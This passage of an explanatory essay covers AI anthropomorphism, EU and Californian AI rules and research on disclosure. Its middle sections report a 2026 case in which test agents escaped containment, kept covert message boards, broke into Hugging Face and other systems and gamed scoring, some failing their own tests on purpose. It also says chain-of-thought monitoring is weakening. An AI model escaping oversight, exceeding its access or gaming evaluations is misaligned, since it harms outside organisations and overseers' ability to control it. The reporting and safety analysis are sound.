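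Some experts complained to Firstpost that the risks had always been clear and that they had warned officials when work on the law began, before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to act on the warning.

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models also carry duties to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a language model, engineers estimate the total *C* from the number of internal values *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

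*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the model's size raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts it over. The test depends on the scale of training, so how human the model sounds doesn't affect the result.

A model's ability to generate language still helps determine whether the rules cover it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. They give a model trained only to play chess or video games as an example of one that doesn't qualify. The exclusion is reasonable, because such a model can do little else, but it means a direct successor to AlphaGo would be exempt from these duties however strangely it played.

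The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, consider the rules a significant shift from reacting to new technology towards anticipating it, but question whether regulators can enforce them.

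### More safety work and a faster race

Governments did far more about AI safety in 2023 than they had after AlphaGo, when the White House set aside fears of superintelligence and South Korea and China mainly planned to build more AI. After ChatGPT, Western governments created testing institutes and legal duties.

They also spent heavily on catching up. In March 2023 Britain announced about £900 million for supercomputers, nine times the initial sum it gave the following month to the taskforce that became its safety institute. Private spending was far larger. Microsoft reportedly agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google rushed to release a rival chatbot. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta was roughly $150 billion in 2023 and more than twice that in 2025, increasingly for AI data centres. In the March letter, the signatories complained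 of an "out-of-control race", which ChatGPT's success had done much to start.

Few businesses had any use for a Go program, but hundreds of millions of people could use a system that understood ordinary sentences. Fluency therefore led governments to create safety institutes, and it also attracted the money that made the institutes' work more urgent. The growth in caution is easy to document, but there is no good measure of whether caution grew as fast as the risk.

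### Did ChatGPT teach itself chemistry?

Some researchers thought the new caution was aimed at the wrong things. Their best example was Senator Chris Murphy's claim on Twitter on 26 March 2023 that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". Murphy wrote that nobody had programmed it to do so, and that it had then made the knowledge available to anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and "we aren't ready".

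Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence was incorrect. She explains in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that the system does not decide to learn anything, and that some of the text its developers trained it on was about chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and accused his critics of bullying politicians away from regulation. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

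Emily Bender, a linguist, and her co-authors made a broader version of the criticism. In 2021 they had called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words without regard to meaning. When the pause letter cited their work, they objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds, arguing in a statement quoted by Mitchell that such language leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports similar complaints that the Future of Life Institute had put imagined catastrophes ahead of more immediate concerns.

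Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told VentureBeat that ChatGPT had caused a "democratization of fear". He welcomed the wider concern but disagreed with its target. Black taxpayers in the United States were being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers, he said, because of an automated system that did not seem like a mind. He also accused OpenAI of deceptive design because ChatGPT showed "thinking" dots, then produced its answer word by word, like a person typing. The dots were a design choice, but language models do produce text piece by piece.

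These critics agree with Vojta Kovařík that anthropomorphism misleads people. But he expects people who see the systems more clearly to be more wary of them, while Mitchell thinks they would worry less about superintelligence and more about bias, disinformation and secretive companies.

Governments kept addressing older concerns about AI as they responded to fear of chatbots. Blumenthal's list included housing discrimination, and the EU kept its strict rules for hiring and welfare decisions when it added rules for general-purpose models. Biden's order also covered both older and newer risks. The critics may be right that the older harms lost public attention, but that is harder to measure.

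Mitchell was right about how ChatGPT learned chemistry. But Murphy was partly right too, because no engineer had written rules of chemistry into the model or chosen exactly which chemical skills it would acquire, so developers had to find out afterwards what it could do. In December 2023, Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions, read the manuals of laboratory robots and wrote the code to carry out the reactions. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July against chemical and biological misuse.

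Murphy's concern had by then moved closer to that of most voters. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes an essay in which Murphy accused the leading companies of racing to release "job-killing AGI". His tweet had identified a danger that companies later took seriously, but it misdescribed the cause. The mistake matters for regulation because a law against machines that decide to teach themselves would have missed ChatGPT, while a duty to test what a model can help its users make would have applied whether or not the model sounded like a person.

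## The agent incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's "An Alien Mind"

By 2026 the models that companies were testing for such dangers had both the fluency of ChatGPT and the training of a game-playing agent. Developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, and people leave them to work for hours with little supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own. Agents completed some tasks that took four to eight hours, although a person had to step in at least once in more than half of these successes.

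One common method assigns credit much as Facebook's researchers did for their bargaining chatbots, but compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt *i* that earns the reward *r*ᵢ gets the credit:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average *r* of all the attempts)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and a success earns 1 point. If two succeed, each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. If the task is too hard to solve honestly and one attempt earns the point by cheating, that attempt gets 0.875 and the seven honest ones get −0.125. The CoastRunners boat learned to circle its lagoon in much the same way. A language model can look for shortcuts on any computer it can reach and explain them to other agents in English.

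### How the agents got out

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software. It had tried to keep them off the internet but switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from late August, traces the trouble back to May. During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in a shared part of its systems, and some of the agents reached the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related breakdown in early July did not understand what it meant. Engineers rebuilt the affected service and testing resumed, but within days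 the agents had a new message board.

Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, then investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's invitation. They revised the count to roughly 700 (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents in the wider collaboration at about 1,200.

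A rough calculation shows why the message board mattered so much. Suppose each agent has a 0.2% chance of finding a way out on its own. Two or three of the 1,200 would then get out. If they can all read the same board, the chance that somebody finds a way out and everyone can follow is:

1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

The 0.2% figure is invented, and real agents running the same model would not be independent. But sharing can make a rare individual failure common.

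The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, so they reached these systems without breaking out of any containment. They mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

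Another case came to light in September, when Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI had known for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki and used it as a bulletin board (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents posted there under 3,700 names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers soon found signs of similar activity on other websites.

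The known damage was small. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect its own customers' data. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's records.

### What was strange about articulate agents

The agents at OpenAI wrote in clipped but mostly readable English, and their reason for attacking Hugging Face was odd. Most of them had already found the answer to their test through a shortcut. They had also read online that the test checked how an answer was obtained, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. OpenAI compares this with the boat race, though the agent in that case did gain points.

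Their scruples were just as uneven. While the group was breaking into Hugging Face's servers, one agent proposed sending the owner of some data a single polite email to ask for access. It flagged the email as an ethical concern, and another agent rejected the idea. An agent that had hesitated to harm real systems carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, adds that some agents agreed to fail their own tests so that the rest could learn more about the scoring.

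In one of Anthropic's cases, its model Mythos 5 reasoned that what it was about to do would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It then published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. An older model recognised that it had reached a real company and continued anyway, while a newer one stopped when it came to the same conclusion. Anthropic hopes the difference reflects progress but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

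Ordinary users would have seen none of this. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. That is good news about the product, but it also means a pleasant conversation with ChatGPT is almost no evidence of what the underlying model may do when it faces an impossible task without those controls. The agents fit Vojta Kovařík's distinction well, because they could behave in ways no sensible person would and still not feel alien to talk to.

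Models from more than one company behaved this way. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five leading models tried to cheat, at rates between 8% and 14%.

### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, eleven days after the company's report. Much of the essay is about power, although its title stresses strangeness.

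Pachocki's argument about alienness starts from how developers make AI systems. He calls AI "grown more than designed" because engineers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and get a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Because this process differs from the one that produced human minds, he thinks people cannot assume that AI will hold human principles or extend them to a new situation as a person would. His example is the Hugging Face agents, which kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had learned. He does not say that the models seem odd in conversation. Kahn's summary, that AI is "akin to an alien lifeform", goes further than the essay.

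Pachocki's warnings about capability would mostly apply to a humanlike system too. He warns that models are becoming better than any person at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that AI can be dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He also has "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. An AI with familiar motives, such as greed or ambition, could do great harm with these abilities.

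The case for slowing down depends on AI systems being both alien and capable of harm. The burning boat was very alien but harmless. The same kind of unpredictability is more dangerous in a system that can break into other companies' computers.

Pachocki's most interesting claim for the dispute about fluency is that OpenAI's main safety method is becoming less reliable. The method is to read the chain of thought, the steps that reasoning models write out in words before they act. Training scores the result and not the written steps, so the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of them. But the models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

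Fluency thus gave researchers a safeguard they never had with game-playing agents. Investigators could read what the agents wrote as they attacked Hugging Face, whereas KataGo can't explain why it rates a doomed group of stones as safe. But there was so much text that the investigators had to use other AI models to analyse it, and Greenblatt, quoted by Kahn, said the models' analysis often missed key details or was wrong. He also warned that later models may not reason or communicate in natural language. Such a system could still talk politely to customers, but it would be more alien and harder to check.

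Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment (making AI try to do the right thing) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until companies have shared minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Pachocki's argument fits poorly with his own company's conduct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is also how it justified its search for computing power in 2017. Kahn finds his reasoning partly circular, since the strongest argument Pachocki sees for building smarter models quickly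 is the need to defend against other AI. Pachocki's wish to slow down and build defences at the same time is coherent, but he doesn't explain how a company could do both while its competitors refuse to slow down.

### Letters, a resignation and inquiries

Employees had asked for a slower pace before the essay appeared. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Pachocki was one of them. Collecting so many names takes time, so the organisers had probably begun before the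 disclosure. Their request also concerned AI that builds AI, and would have made sense even if no agents had escaped.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had analysed Bing's hostility in 2023, supported the substance of what Coxon wrote. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but said self-improvement was happening "faster than we thought". Both men were mainly worried about capability.

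American politicians reacted quickly, mostly with questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned Senate investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, another senator asked how OpenAI had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites and whether it had restricted the outside investigators. The senator quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton and two other speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

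That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was reportedly asking other countries to endorse principles that discourage new AI regulators.

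Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption may cover such tests. An American bill drafted just before the disclosures had a similar gap, because it required companies to report loss of control only if it happened outside structured testing. Legislators had concentrated on products that reach the public, but these agents caused trouble before they were released.

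The companies made the most concrete changes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found suspicious runs and later paused some reinforcement learning. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

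### Strangeness, damage or insiders' warnings

The amount of damage can't explain this response, since ordinary criminals steal far more data without prompting anyone to propose a new government department. The presence of an outside victim did matter. In May, an OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages, the strangest part of the affair, but testing continued. The company began its large changes only after the agents broke into someone else's systems. Something similar may have happened with Sydney, if the complaint from India in November 2022 was genuine.

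Politicians described the agents' conduct as familiar human wrongdoing. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. Three state legislators warned of models "going rogue" in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The pointless attempt to fool a nonexistent check is stranger than hacking, but harder to convey in a headline. The politicians' responses fit Seth Herd's prediction that people would recoil when agents that seemed to have intentions acted on the wrong ones.

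Insiders' warnings seem to have mattered at least as much. Coxon's posts reached a huge audience, and OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" made the concern hard to dismiss as science fiction. Insiders had predicted loss of control for years, but their warnings got more attention after the incidents. Without those warnings, many readers might have taken the break-in for an ordinary security failure. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki, once discovered, gave politicians another reason to demand answers, and their anger was directed more at the company than at the machines.

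The available surveys do not show that the incidents changed public opinion overall. Pew's finding that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI dates from June 2026, before the disclosures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August, about the same as in late 2024. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, which looks more like a response to politics than to agents. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation. The Rutgers survey was too early to capture any effect of the September revelations.

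Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) better shows how people responded to the story itself. In July and August the firm had focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women rate messages about AI as they heard them. The argument for safety rules that worked with all the groups began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then presented the Hugging Face incident as an emerging problem, and ended with possible catastrophes. This suggests that the incident helped connect everyday complaints with dangers that had seemed remote, though focus groups are not representative samples and the firm was looking for persuasive messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the growing concern about safety coincided with a backlash over electricity bills and jobs before the November elections.

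### Whether "rogue" is the wrong word

Some critics think talk of rogue agents repeats the mistake of seeing a person in the machine. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls such talk the wrong story and a distraction. Kahn describes a related dispute over podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's claim that the agents had created several AI "civilizations" through their activity on the message board. Patel's critics said this drew attention away from OpenAI's poor security. Kahn accepted that the company was responsible but defended the metaphor as a way to help non-specialists see why the incident was serious.

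A scientific version of the objection came in 2025, when Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on whether AI models "scheme" with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argued that the earlier researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into their animals, and that researchers who test AI risked doing the same. It is easy to make this mistake with OpenAI's logs, because out of an enormous number of messages, people quote the ones that sound most like a conspiracy. On the German wiki, agents used the word "swarm" in only three posts.

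Anthropic avoids most of this language in its account. It reports no evidence that a model pursued a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the models that believed they were in a simulation, but less so for the model that recognised a real target and carried on, where the conclusion is more convenient for the company.

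Describing the incidents in plainer words shows how much of the concern depends on dramatic language. Agents said to have "sacrificed themselves" submitted failing answers so that others could learn how the scoring worked. This description removes the heroism but still shows coordination that nobody authorised. It also still attributes a goal to the agents, which would be hard to avoid. They left their test environment to get better marks. An observer who assumed they were trying to pass a test could have predicted that they would target the scoring system, while one who assumed they wanted freedom would have guarded against the wrong thing.

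OpenAI's changes to training fit the first reading. The company now rewards models for saying that a task is broken or stopping safely, and it is building exercises to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Many security experts also recommend an openly anthropomorphic approach, treating an AI agent like an employee who might turn against the company. In practice, this means limiting what each agent can access and watching the network for suspicious activity. Companies can do this without deciding whether the agent has motives, and Kahn notes that they have never needed to read their employees' minds to take such precautions.

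## Rules and designs that make AI show it is a machine

If visible strangeness makes people suitably careful, honest signs that a system is a machine should do the same. Designers have proposed several such signs, and since 2025 lawmakers in Europe and California have made some of them compulsory. Researchers can test whether they work by labelling a chatbot as an AI while leaving its answers unchanged. Most of the proposed or required signs identify the system as a machine, but this helps people less than showing them where it is likely to be wrong.

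### Exposed settings and robotic voices

Vojta Kovařík's mildest proposal was to show users the model's controls. In *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*, he recalls that the original interface of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, let users change how the model produced text. He thought this interface disguised the machine less than a chat window does, although it was clunky and most people would not have understood the controls. He imagined a program that starts as an ordinary chatbot and gradually gives the user more settings to change. It would also reveal the hidden instructions that a company adds before every conversation.

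One of these settings, temperature, determines how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If a model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it picks that token with probability:

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

If three possible next words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the model picks the first about 91% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 52% of the time at a temperature of 2. Someone who raises the temperature and gets three different answers to the same question can see that chance affected each one, however confident it sounded. Kovařík had no evidence that users would draw this conclusion.

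Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, wanted a sign that nobody could miss. In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they propose that every talking AI pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices in the 1960s. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying a tone of frequency *a* by one of frequency *b* gives two new tones:

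cos(2π*at*) × cos(2π*bt*) = ½ cos(2π(*a* − *b*)*t*) + ½ cos(2π(*a* + *b*)*t*)

Schneier and Raghavan suggest running AI voices through a modulator set between 30 and 80 hertz, at a strength of at least 20%. A spoken vowel consists of tones at whole multiples of one frequency, such as 200, 400 and 600 hertz. A 30-hertz modulator adds tones at 170, 230, 370 and 430 hertz, which do not fit this pattern, so the voice sounds metallic. The effect works in any language and on clips as short as a second, and decades of films and television have taught people to recognize it as the sound of a machine.

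Several readers thought the samples sounded like a bad telephone line, and one with slightly impaired hearing could barely follow the strongest version. Others pointed out that criminals would not use the modulator. Schneier and Raghavan had expected this objection and answered that most AI voices come from large companies that could adopt the standard.

One reader argued that the standard would leave people more exposed to criminals, and a calculation shows how it could. Suppose that of 100 natural-sounding callers, 50 are people, 45 are honest AI systems and 5 are scammers using AI. If the honest systems switch to robotic voices, the share of scammers among the remaining 55 natural-sounding callers rises from 5% to 9%. People should then trust a natural voice less, but they may trust it more because they have learned to expect AI to sound robotic. The standard would still help people who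 remembered that scammers ignore it.

### Counterfeit people and seeming consciousness

In a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for governments to outlaw making "counterfeit people" and passing them along. He compared them to forged money. Most banknotes carry a pattern that copying machines recognise, and he wanted phones, computers and televisions to detect a similar mark in AI output and interrupt it with a warning. He also wanted severe penalties for removing the mark, and liability for companies whose products people misuse.

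Some philosophers thought Dennett's wish to forbid machines to pose as humans fit poorly with his earlier work, which held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does. By that standard, a capable chatbot might have real beliefs. Others answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person, so he could accept that a machine has beliefs and still forbid it to pose as a human. For the same reason, a rule against impersonation would not stop people from seeing AI systems as agents with goals, as Seth Herd wants them to.

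Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies could soon build systems that seem conscious by combining fluent language with a personality, a long memory and apparent desires. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, but expects some users to believe they are and to campaign for the machines' rights. He therefore wants designers, "perhaps by law", to build in "moments of disruption" that remind users of the system's limits. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he adds that an AI should not claim to feel shame, guilt or jealousy, or to want to live independently.

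Microsoft tried a crude version of this in February 2023, when it made Bing's chatbot end any conversation about its feelings. The change stopped the alarming replies and probably made the product look more predictable than it was.

Suleyman's essay also shows how a campaign against humanlike AI can make people less cautious about behavior nobody designed. He writes that it is an "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism" to fear that deception or runaway self-improvement could emerge without anyone designing it. But the Hugging Face agents of 2026 spent days trying to fool a scoring system, though nobody had designed them to. People who had learned to see AI purely as a tool might have been slower to expect this.

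### What the law requires

The most far-reaching disclosure rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the rule is meant to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust", which is close to what Kovařík hoped visible strangeness would do. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July, but they apply only after formal adoption in every official language (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

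Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions does not count as telling people they are dealing with an AI, and neither does calling the system an "assistant" or writing that it "uses LLMs". The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. An AI agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it is acting for.

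The rule slightly supports Schneier and Raghavan's idea. Under the guidelines, a robotic voice is one reason to consider an interaction obviously with a machine, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, reads the law the same way. But a distinctive tone is not enough on its own, and a company can't rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people might use the system and fail to realise what it is.

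California passed a narrower law in October 2025. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The table compares that draft with the two laws.

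| Rules | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI | Repeated reminders |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Everyone, by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as companions and financial advice |
| California, 2025 law | Known minors, and anyone if a reasonable person would be misled | At least every three hours for known minors |
| China, December 2025 draft | All users | When a user shows signs of dependence, plus a prompt to take a break after two hours |

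California's bill was broader until late amendments removed the reminders every three hours for users not known to be minors. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters as a result of those amendments. The remaining duty to adults applies only if they would be misled, so it does little for someone who knows a companion is artificial and has become attached to it anyway. Many of the people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement were in that position.

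California has since gone beyond requiring notices, with measures that limit what a chatbot does regardless of how human it seems. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can spend with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, and the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 39 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

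Disclosure rules protect less against the dangers revealed in the summer of 2026. The EU's disclosure requirement took effect after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it excludes messages between machines and most testing before release. The danger from OpenAI's agents did not come from anyone mistaking them for people, so the requirement would not have addressed it even if it had applied.

### Whether disclosure makes people careful

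In the best-known field experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), either a chatbot or a human worker made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the bot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by nearly 80%.

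The customers described the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales pitch had not changed. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later or when customers had used AI before. These customers became more cautious, but the experiment can't show whether their caution was appropriate, since someone who turns down a financial product may be better or worse off. It does show that they were reacting to the disclosure rather than to anything the bot did, so the disclosure would presumably have hurt a fair offer as much as a bad one.

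Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used a task that makes it easier to tell whether caution benefited participants. Participants played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each participant's partner was either a person or a bot that learned how to encourage cooperation. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others.

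The bots got more cooperation than human partners did, but only when participants believed the bots were human. Participants who knew they were playing a bot continued to cooperate less, even after many rounds in which it had been willing to cooperate. Here, being told they were playing a bot made people too cautious.

Neither experiment used a modern language model, and later results look quite different. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by a language model about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but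 the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

This agrees with the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which an AI label reduced people's trust in flattering advice but not its influence on them. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast with the 2019 results. A customer can hang up as soon as a bot identifies itself, and a player decides how far to trust a partner in every round. But someone who has read an argument has already taken in its content, and knowing its origin doesn't make it less convincing. People may also have become used to AI since 2019, but no experiment has repeated the sales calls with a current model.

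Labels may not stop people from treating a machine as a person. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research suggesting that anthropomorphism is automatic and can persist after someone has explained what the machine is. It also notes that the industry has no accepted standard for finding and reducing the hazards of humanlike features, so individual workers are left to manage them. In 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, warned that repeatedly reminding isolated users that their main source of comfort isn't real could hurt them. This is a plausible concern about the three-hourly notices, but it still needs to be tested in a trial.

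### General suspicion and selective caution

A label that did make people more suspicious could still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, and a user working alone is right with probability *q*. If a warning makes the user reject the system's answer in an extra share *d* of cases, without regard to whether the answer is right, accuracy changes by:

*d*(*q* − *p*)

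If a system is right 90% of the time and its user is right 50% of the time, blanket suspicion that leads the user to reject an extra 10% of answers lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the system were right only 40% of the time, the same suspicion would raise accuracy by 1 point. Blanket suspicion therefore helps only when the system is worse than its user, and it does more harm as systems improve. A useful warning has to make people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

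In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that an AI system's expressions of uncertainty seem to make people more appropriately cautious. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title. Participants who saw these had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. A further analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

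The more humanlike warning, written in the first person, worked best. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The experiment does not prove that first-person wording is better, but it also does not support the idea that a warning has to sound mechanical. One of Schneier's readers suggested a rule against chatbots saying "I", which would have prohibited the more successful wording.

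In a second study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested what else in an answer affects reliance. Among 308 participants, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system gave its sources. They also relied less on them when the explanation contradicted itself, which is a real fault that people can see for themselves. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' second experiment had an effect similar to that of the contradictions.

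These results also help explain why presenting the AI as a nameless black box worked in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. Participants got feedback after every problem, and the plain presentation may have helped them learn from it. Without feedback, the presentation might only have made them more reluctant to use the AI at all.

### Honest and invented strangeness

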